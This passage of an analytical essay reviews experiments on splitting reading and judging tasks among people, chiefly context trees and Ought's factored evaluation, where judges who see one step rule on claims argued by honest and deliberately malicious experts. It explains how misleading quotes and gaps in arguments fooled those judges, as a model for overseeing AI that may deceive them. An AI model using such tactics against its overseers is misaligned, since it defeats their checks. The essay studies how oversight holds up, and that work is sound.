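The reported spreads show roughly how small a difference could pass the test. For the story, the standard deviation between outcomes, averaged over all values of $k$, was 0.127 for the tree and 0.105 for whole-source readers. With 100 draws from each, a difference of about 0.04 would be significant. That is about a quarter of a scene, since one scene is worth 0.17 at $k = 6$. If Verroios and Bernstein had drawn 1,000 outcomes at a time from the same workers, a difference of about 0.014 would have been significant.

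The significant result for the story therefore doesn't imply a large gap, and a repeat with new workers could plausibly reverse it. The film's null result is more informative than most, because the test would probably have detected a difference of more than about 0.05. The tree and the whole-source viewers were close among these particular workers, but neither test provides much evidence about other workers.

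### Three times the work, at any length

The tree was the most expensive of the three main methods for both the story and the film. The freelancers who supplied the answer key are a useful fourth comparison.

| | Film | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $60 | $22 |
| Global | $80 | $40 |
| Context tree | $210 | $70 |
| Freelancers for the answer key | $160 | $80 |

For the film, the tree cost $50 more than the four experienced reviewers whose judgments it was meant to reproduce, so a requester who wanted the best ratings would have hired the reviewers instead.

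Verroios and Bernstein also worked out how the tree's cost depends on the length of the source. Let there be $n$ segments of $T$ minutes each, let each worker combine $b$ items, and let $r$ workers do every task. If $n$ is a power of $b$, the number of groups at all layers above the segments is

$$S = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + \frac{n}{b} = \frac{n-1}{b-1}.$$

On the way up, workers take in all $n$ segments at the bottom and one representative segment for each of the $S$ groups. Verroios and Bernstein assume that reading and writing the summaries takes about as long as viewing those representative segments, which adds another $S$. The upward phase therefore costs the equivalent of $n + 2S$ segments. On the way down, workers go through the $n$ segments again and rate the groups above them, for another $n + S$. Adding the two phases and multiplying by the time per segment and the number of workers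 gives

$$\text{tree} = rT\left(2n + 3\,\frac{n-1}{b-1}\right), \qquad \text{local} = rTn.$$

For 30 three-minute segments in groups of three, with four workers per task, the formula gives 20.7 hours of work for the tree and 6 for the local method. At $10 an hour, that is $207 and $60, almost exactly what rating the film's scenes cost. The match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Verroios and Bernstein set the payments and adjusted them to get good work quickly.

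Coordination accounted for the extra 14.7 hours, about 70% of the total, which workers spent building context and passing it on. Leaving out the downward phase and giving people only the root summary would save less than three of those hours, because someone still has to rate the segments. For the story, though, this change would have sacrificed almost no accuracy.

The tree has a labour ratio of 13.8 compared with one person who watches all 30 segments once, in an hour and a half. This is close to the rough figure of 12 for Ought's reading questions, but the resemblance is mostly accidental, because four people do every task in the tree. With one person per task, the ratio would be about 3.5.

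The formula also shows that the tree never becomes cheaper than a single reader as the source gets longer. For long sources, the tree takes about three times as much work as the local method when workers combine four items at a time, and 3.5 times as much when they combine three. Even with very large groups and one worker per task, people go through every segment twice. One reader at the same hourly wage was therefore cheaper for both sources in the experiment, and would be for any source one reader could manage.

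The tree can save elapsed time. For a television series 81 times as long as the film in this example, one viewer would need more than 120 hours of watching, while a tree with groups of three would need about 1,700 hours of labour. But the tree would need only four more layers of summaries than it does for the film, because each layer triples the length it can cover. Workers can do all the ratings on the way down at the same time, since the rescaling can wait until everyone has finished. With enough workers, the tree could finish while the lone viewer was still watching the early seasons.

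The cost comparison changes when machines write the lower summaries. In Wu and colleagues' method, human labellers worked on one piece of the tree at a time and a model filled in the rest, whereas in 2014 people had to do all of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

### One story, one film and one set of summaries

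The 210 outcomes differ only in the ratings made on the way down. Verroios and Bernstein used one set of summaries for each source because they expected another round of writing and voting to produce summaries of about the same quality. That may be true on average, but a mystery can depend on a single detail. If a second set of workers had left the snow out of their summaries, everyone who rated the segments afterwards would have lacked that clue.

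Workers in later steps may correct some errors of this kind. In *Dropping the Baton?* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), 325 crowd workers worked on a fictional terrorist plot in a series of steps, each building on the last. Mistakes carried over into later steps, but workers in those steps partly corrected both false leads and omissions. A context tree offers fewer chances for such corrections because its summaries are fixed before the rating begins.

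Using only one story and one film is a more serious limit. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a methods paper on brain imaging, explains that the materials in an experiment are a source of random variation, just as the participants are. Ten ratings per segment help with variation among people, but not with variation among stories or films. The results for the story and the film already differed on whether the root summary is enough, and with only one of each, nobody can tell whether the cause was the medium, the length or the particular plot.

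Sheinfeld (2016), in *Video Summarization using Causality Graphs*, tried the method on three more films, each five to eight minutes long, and found a weakness in it. In one film, Cupid accidentally shoots two arrows into a man named Tommy, who falls in love with his own reflection. Much later, Cupid stops Tommy from falling off a ledge and happens to pull out one of the arrows, which lets Tommy fall in love with a woman named Lauryn. The rescue's rating in the context tree was too low for it to appear in a half-length cut of the film, so the cut showed Tommy's change of heart without its cause.

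To fix this, Sheinfeld asked workers which earlier events had directly caused each important later one, and put the strongest causes back in. Twenty people per film compared the new cut with one made from the context tree alone, and 18, 16 and 15 of them preferred the new one. They judged whole cuts, not ratings of single scenes, and Sheinfeld had also changed the method by having workers rate written descriptions of very short shots. Still, the strong preference for all three films suggests that a context tree can produce good ratings for most scenes and still miss a link between two distant ones.

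One person could finish either source in the 2014 experiment in an evening, and a context tree is least useful for sources that short. Verroios and Bernstein also tried the method on something much larger, a puzzle made of 462,400 words in a square grid. When workers marked the words that belonged to a sequence, such as names of animals, the marked words formed letters and numbers. Sequences of those letters and numbers then formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, the player's racket and torso were largely missing. Workers who had seen the rough picture then rated which pieces mattered to it, and the missing parts became much clearer. The puzzle had no local or whole-source group for comparison, so it shows that the method can run at that scale but not how much accuracy it loses.

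## Judges who see one step, scored against experts who read the whole text

The raters in a context tree judge for themselves, using other people's summaries. In Ought's 2019 experiments, slice workers instead had to decide whether to believe someone who had read the whole text. This is closer to what overseers of advanced AI would face, since they may have to accept or reject a model's answer when they can't follow all of its work.

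### From producing answers to checking them

Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because answers are easier to check than to produce. Another reason was more practical. After a few experiments, Ought found that answering any interesting question in small pieces took an extremely large tree of subquestions. An oracle, a helper with full information, could have answered most of these directly, so that participants worked only on the hardest branches, but someone would still have had to choose those branches. If an adversary chooses them, and wins by finding one where the splitting fails, the result is already very close to factored evaluation.

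Ought also saw little point in having a crowd rebuild, piece by piece, an answer that an expert or trained model could already give. It thought the crowd would be more useful for telling good answers from bad ones.

The last reason concerns training. Factored generation gives a model examples to imitate. A model that can't copy them exactly will write something a little different, and the examples alone don't show whether the difference matters. Changing one word in a summary may leave it just as good or reverse its meaning. In factored evaluation, people choose the better of two answers, and developers can use that choice directly as a reward.

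### Questioning an honest and a malicious expert

To imitate a future in which AI systems know more than the people overseeing them, Ought kept its judges from reading the text. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019), the transcript of an Ought conference talk, gives the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. Two experts read an encyclopedia article about it. One tells the judge that the ship could have worked, and the other says it could not. The judge, who has never heard of the project, asks for the best argument that the first answer is better, and then asks how strong that argument is. The experts disagree about its strength too, so a new judge has to choose between their two replies, seeing only those replies and the question they answer. That judge can also ask questions, and the process stops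 when a judge can choose without asking any.

Most of the 2019 games used album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. The judge had to work out what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. One expert was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Neither expert could lie about a quotation's wording or position in the review, so every dispute could in principle end with words that both had to accept.

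Ought wanted the honest answer to win consistently, even against a very skilful malicious expert. By October 2019 it had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it published no figure for how often the honest expert won. Lack of labour was probably not the main problem, because Ought reported that more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total, which was more than all the Mosaic and Relay trials of 2018 took together.

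The trees of subquestions remained too large. In an extreme case Ought describes, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and still nobody could choose an answer to the original question. The rules allow trees to grow quickly. If every judge asks all six questions, two layers contain 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions and three contain 258. The 42 subquestions in the unfinished tree would fill only two such layers, though Ought doesn't describe the tree's actual shape.

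Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed to argue over a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This made games much easier to finish, but the result then depended on the honest expert contesting the right point.

Ought had hoped that participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. They found some tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or the conventions of music reviews. Finding more general strategies required concentrated work, preferably by people who knew some probability and logic. One proposal was to ask the experts how sure they were and which parts of each answer were likely to mislead. Another was to ask them for a procedure for choosing between the answers, and then follow it.

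William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. Ought thought none of these ideas was sufficient alone, but its next experiment looks much like Saunders's suggestion, because judges no longer asked questions and only checked arguments that experts had already built.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

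For each trial in the 2020 experiment, an expert read a film review from the Roger Ebert collection and made a true or deliberately false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The same expert then built the best case for the claim as a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the root claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert chose rebuttal quotes to undermine each step. When the claim was false, the first expert did much the same job as the malicious expert in the Pitchfork game.

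Ought tested each claim at three depths:

- **Depth 0:** judges saw only the claim.
- **Depth 1:** judges saw the claim, up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 characters of rebuttal quotes.
- **Depth 2:** some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was.

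No judge was meant to see more than one step of a tree. In debate, by contrast, which Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who usually sees the whole exchange.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where the average tree had 4.2 steps.

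Two settings turn these judgments into a verdict. The percentile determines which of a step's judgments counts, from the most sceptical to the most trusting. The threshold is the value that judgment must exceed for the step to pass. Suppose four people put a step's probability at 30%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The 25th percentile, found by interpolating between the two lowest judgments, is 52.5%, so the step passes a threshold of 50%. The 50th percentile is 65%, so the same step fails a threshold of 75%.

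A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought calls this a weakest-link rule. It suits a judge who faces a dishonest expert, because one bad step is enough to expose a false claim. The rule also rejects a true claim if a single step is wrongly failed.

### Fewer than half of the true claims accepted

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the settings that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

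| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total trees | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Percentile used | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold used | 59% | 69% | 23% |

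Ought says it restricted its analysis to 49 trees, but the figures for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include the two trees it had left out. This makes little difference, since accuracy at depth 1 would be between 0.63 and 0.67 without them.

An accuracy of 0.69 is less impressive given that rejecting every claim unread would score 0.51. The judges rejected nearly all the false claims, but mostly by accepting few claims of any kind. At depth 2 they accepted 11 of 49 claims and rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

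Still, the evidence they saw seems to have helped. Someone who picked 11 of these 49 claims at random would get at least ten true ones less than once in 500 tries. That calculation is too generous, since Ought chose the best settings after seeing the results. But Ought chose the settings the same way at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, and the best ones picked out only two true claims. Choosing the settings afterwards is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

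The evidence that a second layer of argument helps is much weaker. Judges reached one more correct verdict at depth 2 than at depth 1, on two fewer trees. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims instead of 200 characters of quotes, although part of the subclaim text was standard wording that contained no useful information. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

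### The same judgments under other settings

Most of the apparent success at depth 2 depends on the settings. The first row below repeats the best result, and the other rows apply different settings to the same judgments.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
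| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Most people would probably have chosen the settings in the third row in advance, and those settings give 29 correct verdicts out of 49. The last row gives 27, only two more than rejecting everything.

Ought also reports that, at the 25th percentile, nine of the false claims had a step below 25%, but only one of the true claims did. If judges rejected only those ten claims, they would get 32 of 49 right, an accuracy of 0.65. They would accept 23 of the 24 true claims but also 16 of the 25 false ones. This rule is nearly as accurate as the best setting but makes almost the opposite errors. A user who wanted to flag a few doubtful claims to check more closely might prefer it, but it would be a poor way to supervise a model that was trying to deceive people.

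The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely, often about the same step given the same evidence. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false. Nearly all the judges, in some cases, believed a true claim, but there was no false claim that nearly all of them rejected. Averaging the judgments would therefore have let more false claims through, and the best settings relied on the most sceptical judge instead.

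Scoring a step at the 1st percentile of its judgments practically means using the lowest one. An average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments, so a single overly pessimistic judge could give a true claim a low score.

The problem gets worse as trees get deeper. Ought hoped to use depth-5 trees, which might cover whole collections of books. With three subclaims under every claim, a depth-2 tree has four steps and a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. If true claims survive four steps 42% of the time, and the steps fail independently, each step passes about 80% of the time. Practically no true claim would survive 121 steps at that rate. To keep recall at 42%, each step would have to pass 99.3% of the time. A less strict rule or more judges per step could lower this requirement, but extra depth can't help much until the individual steps become far more reliable.

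### How a quotation misleads without its text

Some of the judges' mistakes were reasonable given what they had seen. Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities. Let $S$ be a false claim, $q$ a short quote in its favour and $t$ the full review. In many of the trees,

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

Two judges can both reason faultlessly about the claim and still disagree, because it is probably true given only the quote but very unlikely given the review.

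A probability of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour, and 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review must shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. If one sentence does all of this, the other expert can quote it and the judge will reject the claim. But the evidence could also be spread over five sentences that each shift the odds by a factor of 1.7, since $1.7^5 \approx 14$. A rebuttal with room to quote one of them would lower the judge's estimate from 0.6 to just 0.47.

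Sometimes a slightly longer quote would have solved the problem, perhaps 300 characters instead of 200. In other cases the relevant context was spread across the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long. Irony and figurative language caused particular trouble because the literal meaning often looked more plausible out of context.

In one tree, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film became one about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but both phrases sound as if they describe teenagers.

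The quotes match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), a film about an undercover agent who joins an anarchist cell. In the full review, "rich kids" is part of Vishnevetsky's complaint that the film undermines its own politics by relying on a cliché about activists. The phrase explains the characters' motives, not their age. The group's members include an expert hacker and a medic called Doc, a former aid worker who trained at Stanford. Someone who had read about Doc would be unlikely to imagine a school club.

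Ought found it hard to fit such clues into a short rebuttal, but in this case several would have fitted. The phrases "core members of the group", "team medic Doc" and "a Stanford-trained former aid worker" total about 75 characters, well under the limit of 200. They would have shown that at least one activist was an adult, though a judge might still have wondered about the others. The context was lost partly because of the words the rebutting expert chose, and a more practised expert might have restored some of it.

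The same problem can affect a true claim. Ought gives the example of a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one small indignity after another. She deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Someone who reads the whole paragraph will notice that the reviewer sympathises with Ruth and likes the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. An expert who correctly claims that the reviewer admires the film can therefore offer only weak quotes, and the judge has good reason to doubt the claim.

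Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like this, since a tree could give each incident its own subclaim. That may work for Ruth, but it is less likely to work where the effect comes from the order of the sentences or from a tone that becomes clear only gradually, because someone would have to describe that effect before a judge could check it.

### Why the judges got about twenty claims wrong

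To find out why the judges erred, Ought reviewed the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims the judges had accepted and 12 true claims they had rejected. (The precision and accuracy it reports for the same settings imply eight accepted false claims, and Ought doesn't explain the difference.) The error in a tree could have several causes.

| Error | Cause | Trees |
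|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9 trees) | Judges overlooked that key evidence was absent | 8 |
| | Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | Root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | Expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12 trees) | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect, so a small tree was unconvincing | 6 |
| | Truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 |
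| | Tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 |
| | Claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

The two main causes of accepted false claims occurred together in seven of the nine trees, so the table can't show which mattered more. They are also closely related, because gaps in an argument are hard to notice, especially when the argument is complicated.

One of these trees concerned a film banned in China. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite the ban. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese communism, described the charged reaction to it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic view of history. None of the subclaims included the reviewer being glad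 that the politics were spreading, but anyone reading them quickly would probably accept the root claim.

The rebutting expert knew this but couldn't say it, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a review doesn't point out logical gaps in an argument made after it was written. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, supported by quotes. This would probably have helped with the Chinese film, where the judges needed to be told which question to ask more than they needed another passage from the review.

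Judges could also have been more suspicious. An expert had searched the whole review for the best quotes to show them. If the reviewer had praised the spread of the political message, a stronger quote should have been easy to find. A weak quote chosen by a motivated expert is therefore evidence against the claim. People can probably learn to reason this way, and Ought listed better instructions and training among its remedies.

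The experts' mistakes seem to have mattered more for the rejected true claims. Mistakes in constructing the claims, subclaims or quotes contributed substantially to eight of the 12. Indirect evidence, the cause most clearly connected with splitting up the text, contributed to six, but Ought also listed another cause for five of those. With better trees, judges might therefore have accepted many of the true claims even if they had seen just as little of the review. Ought had not tried any of its proposed remedies when it published these results.

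### No independent reader of the whole review

Ought didn't ask anyone outside the experiment to read the reviews and judge the same claims. Because the experts' answers served as the answer key, the 31-point gap between the depth-2 judges and a perfect score includes the experts' errors. Ought found eight doubtful labels among the judges' mistakes. As a rough correction, a reader who agreed with the experts on four of those eight and on all of the other 41 claims would score 45 out of 49, or 0.92. The true figure could be lower, since Ought looked for doubtful labels only among the judges' errors.

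The depth-2 judges closed about 0.32 of the gap between depth 0 and a perfect score, and 0.39 of the gap between depth 0 and this imaginary reader. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the first figure drops to about 0.10. The choice of settings therefore matters more here than whether the judges are compared with a perfect score or with the imaginary reader.

Ought had set a threshold in advance, but the experiment then changed so much that comparing the results with it was no longer useful. Ought later recommended fixing such choices beforehand. Choosing the settings on half of the trees and scoring them on the other half would have been an even better test, although with about 25 trees in each half the result would still have been very uncertain.

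The claims may have made the task easier than usual. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote both the claims and the trees, and they were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The claims also stayed close to the text. A judge who does poorly under these conditions would probably do worse on claims that need longer chains of inference. However, Ought pointed out that the mixed results make it unlikely that it happened to pick an unusually convenient set of claims.

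The judges were not fully isolated either. The pool of participants was small, so many people judged several steps of the same tree and might have remembered something useful. Ought tried to schedule them on different trees and discarded judgments from people who said they had been influenced. Any information that still carried over would probably have made the judges look better than fully isolated ones.

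Ought reported no working times, so nobody can calculate a labour ratio. Reading a 5,000-character review takes about four minutes. If each of the 32 judgments on an average depth-2 tree took one minute, the judges would have needed eight times as long as a single reader, not counting the two experts, who also had to read the review.

Ought planned larger trees, longer texts and claims written independently of the trees. But it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that first helped people make forecasts. The alignment writer Wei Dai later commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a short post announcing the results. He wrote that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had become of the promised follow-up, but the page showed no reply.

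## Comparisons from crowd work, translation and group decisions

Ought had no independent readers to compare its judges with, but researchers in other fields have made such comparisons while looking for cheap ways to produce written work, questioning a claim about machine translation, and studying why committees choose badly. Their results differ widely. In one study, people working on small pieces did better than people working alone on the whole task. In another, groups whose members each had some of the facts chose the best option less than a quarter as often as groups whose members had all of them.

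### Articles assembled from nine-cent jobs

In 2011 a team at Carnegie Mellon University tested CrowdForge, a system that splits a writing job among workers on Mechanical Turk. One worker outlines an encyclopedia article, with headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several others each look up one fact and give a web address for it. Another worker, who doesn't need to see the rest of the article, turns those facts into a paragraph. The software then pastes the paragraphs together.

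The team produced five articles about New York City in this way and paid eight other people to each write a whole article. Fifteen workers then rated every article from 1 to 5 on facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it.

| | Assembled from pieces | Written by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 |
| Payment per article | $3.26 | $3.05 |
| Average length | 658 words | 393 words |
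| Average rating | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The assembled articles also varied less in quality than those written by one person, and they did about as well as the Simple English Wikipedia's entry on the city, which scored 3.95. The 0.26-point difference between the assembled and individually written articles is only just significant (p = .05), and it is based on 13 articles about a single city.

Dividing the work lost little here because a paragraph about the subway doesn't depend on one about the Dutch settlers. The lone writers also hadn't read any source that the others hadn't, and everyone could search the same web.

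Effort probably mattered more. On Mechanical Turk at the time, the most common payment for a job was three cents, and workers expected to spend seconds or minutes on it. Someone who accepts $3.05 to research and write an article has good reason to stop early, and the lone writers' articles were 40% shorter. A worker who only has to find one fact has little room to cut the work short. The assembled articles took an average of 36 jobs each, at about nine cents a job. If each paragraph took one job, five or six people looked up facts for every heading, which is more research than most people would do alone for three dollars.

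The team matched payments but not hours, so nobody can calculate a labour ratio. The comparison shows that splitting a job can get more out of casual workers for the same money, but it doesn't show how their work would have compared with that of a writer who cared about the result.

A second trial shows the effect of motivation more clearly. The team wanted a table comparing cars for a suburban family with two children. Workers completed it in 54 small jobs for $3.70 in total. The team couldn't get anyone to make a similar table alone, although it offered more than the whole group had earned.

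The outline was the weakest step, because it was the only one that required a view of the whole article and only one person worked on it. One of the five New York articles had a bad outline, which made the finished article worse. In a separate test, 20 workers each wrote an outline for an article on an oil spill, and 20 more each combined the best parts of three of those outlines. Other workers preferred the combined outline to an original one 61% of the time.

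The team also tried the much harder task of turning a research paper from *Science* into a newspaper story. Workers given the whole paper couldn't name its most important finding, so the team gave them the abstract instead. The paper was about how social influence makes songs popular. Most of the workers' opening paragraphs captured this, but none mentioned another important result, that it was highly unpredictable which songs would succeed. Missing context may not explain the omission, because the paper's lead researcher said many professional reporters had missed that result too.

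### Categories without an overview

*Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013) tested whether workers could produce good categories for a collection, such as 100 travel tips, in tasks of about 20 seconds, without any of them seeing the whole collection. Such categories are harder to guess than headings for an article about a city, which most people can guess, because they depend on what is in the collection.

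Their first designs failed. When workers edited one shared hierarchy, it soon became too big to take in, and by the time it had 50 categories they struggled to contribute quickly. When workers compared categories directly, they contradicted one another. Some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader. When workers had to find categories that fitted at least two of the eight to ten tips in front of them, they offered labels as general as "good tips" and "advice".

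In the final version, workers answer questions only about individual tips. Five workers each suggest a category for a tip, and five more vote on the suggestions. Others then see one tip with up to seven of the surviving categories and mark the ones that fit. A program then removes categories with fewer than two tips, removes one of any two categories that contain mostly the same tips, and puts a small category under a larger one if the larger one contains more than 75% of the small one's tips. The program put "flight layovers" under "flights", and "flights" under "air travel tips", although no worker had compared the three.

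Chilton and colleagues paid four information architects, who organise content professionally, $25 an hour to categorise the same three collections of answers from the website Quora.

| | Editing tips (22) | Side-project tips (67) | Travel tips (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade's categories that at least one expert also used | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| An expert's categories that at least one other expert also used | 32% | 70% | 64% |
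| Workers' total time | 7 h 56 min | 16 h 13 min | 16 h 32 min |
| Average expert's time | 1 h 23 min | 2 h 36 min | 2 h 5 min |
| Labour ratio | 5.7 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Cost of Cascade | $35.40 | $109.45 | $224.45 |
| Average cost of one expert | $34.87 | $65.13 | $71.38 |

On average, 50% of Cascade's categories matched an expert's, compared with 55% when one expert's categories were matched against another's. Chilton and colleagues conclude that Cascade reached 91% of the experts' level of agreement.

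That figure favors Cascade. It depends heavily on the smallest collection, where the experts hardly agreed with one another. On the other two, Cascade averaged 52% and the experts 67%, which lowers the figure to 77%. Cascade's categories were also compared with those of four experts, while each expert's were compared with those of only three. The measure also doesn't account for good categories that Cascade never produced. Chilton and colleagues decided for themselves what counted as a match, so a stricter or more lenient judge could have changed all of these numbers.

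They also found about one structural mistake for every five categories. In the side-project collection, "commitment" ended up under "prioritizing" because most tips about commitment also mentioned priorities. No one was assigned to read the finished hierarchy, though anyone who did would probably have noticed the mistake.

Overall, Chilton and colleagues put the workers' time at 43 hours and the average expert's at 6 hours 50 minutes, a labour ratio of 6.3. (The times for the separate collections add up to slightly less and give a ratio of 6.7.) Much of the workers' time is repetition, since five people do every task. With one person per task the ratio would be about 1.3, but the method relies on votes to remove bad suggestions, and nobody tested it without them. The ratio also rose with the size of the collection, probably because more tips lead to more categories and workers have to check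 the tips against them. Chilton and colleagues estimated, but didn't test, that Cascade could finish in five minutes with enough workers online at once.

The categories for the editing tips included both "tips to edit better" and "how to edit better". When Cascade sorted colours, its top level included "green", "seafoam green", "blue", "aqua" and "pastels". Chang, Kittur and Hahn (2016), in *Alloy*, attribute this sort of incoherence to each worker seeing so few items. Workers whose items happen to be alike will draw distinctions that are too fine, and workers whose items have little in common will create categories that are too broad. If the items on one theme are scattered among many workers, the theme may never get a category.

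The Alloy system lets every worker explore the full collection of passages. A worker starts with four random passages and swaps them for others until all four seem to belong in different categories, then searches the collection for passages similar to each. Workers looked at about 15 passages on average before settling on four. A machine-learning program extends their choices to the rest of the collection, and a second group of workers sorts the remaining passages.

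On six collections of web passages, Alloy's groupings agreed with a reference grouping about as well as two people who had read everything agreed with each other. Average agreement was 0.634 for Alloy and 0.645 for the two readers, where 1 means identical groupings. On four of the collections, 84% of Alloy's categories also appeared in the reference grouping, compared with 50% of Cascade's. Alloy cost $20 and Cascade cost $71.

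This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because Alloy also added machine learning and Chang and colleagues ran a simplified version of Cascade. A comparison within Alloy comes closer to doing so. Average agreement on those four collections was 0.52 when all 20 workers explored, and 0.66 when ten explored and ten sorted the leftovers. The sorters had to read the existing categories before placing anything, so they began with an overview. But they also handled the passages that were hardest for the program, and that alone could have raised the score.

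### Translations judged by the sentence and by the article

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, based on bilingual crowd workers' scores for single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had people judge the same translations both by the sentence and by the whole article. The results show how much a judge can miss by seeing one sentence at a time, though they have no bearing on how good machine translation is now, because the systems of that time are long outdated.

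The judges were eight professional translators. Four saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that conveyed its meaning better. The other four saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. Judges could also call a tie. The articles had about eight sentences each.

| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
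| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judging meaning, the translators slightly favored the machine on single sentences, though not significantly, but clearly preferred the human version of whole articles. Leaving out ties, they chose the human translation in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons (46%) and 104 of 178 article comparisons (58%). A simple test of the difference between those two shares gives a p-value of about .01. When they judged the quality of the English, the human translation's share rose from 62% for sentences to 69% for articles, which could easily be chance (p = .16).

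Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgments of four translators who had already seen the articles those sentences came from, so each sentence row in the table comes from two people, while the article rows come from four. The difference in numbers doesn't explain the shift, because the two translators whose sentence judgments of meaning counted chose the human version in 46% of their sentence comparisons and 58% of their article comparisons.

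These judges were experienced, and they caught almost all of the scrambled translations that Läubli and colleagues had planted to check that they were paying attention. They still often disagreed with one another, and there was no answer key to show who was right. The study measures preferences, so we can say the sentence judges made a mistake only if we assume, as Läubli and colleagues do, that the human translations were better.

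One of the articles makes that assumption plausible. The six-sentence article described a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge might find the name a little odd in one sentence, but would know that something was wrong after seeing all of them.

The machine had translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. The sentence judges also saw each sentence separately, so they couldn't detect the inconsistency. This is a concern for factored evaluation, because if the work and the checking are divided at the same places, neither the worker nor the checker will see a mistake that spans two pieces.

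Researchers put up with this because judging single sentences took far less reading per verdict. An eight-sentence article gives one verdict when judged as a whole, but could give eight if each sentence were judged separately. Judging by the sentence was the usual practice in the field.

### Groups that have the answer in pieces

The translators had no chance to confer. Since 1985, psychologists have tested whether people who each hold part of the evidence will put it together if they can talk. They use tasks called hidden profiles, in which the group's combined information favours one option but each member's share favours another.

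*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people have to decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, and so leans towards guilty, although together they have three facts in favour and two against. They would vote unanimously for the wrong verdict, and giving more weight to the most confident voters wouldn't help.

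In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the original experiment with 228 students in groups of four. Each group chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. Candidates B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. Stasser and Titus divided the remaining facts so that B looked best to everyone, or B to half the group and C to the other half. Together, each group's members still had all the facts, and the instructions warned them that others in the group might know things they didn't.

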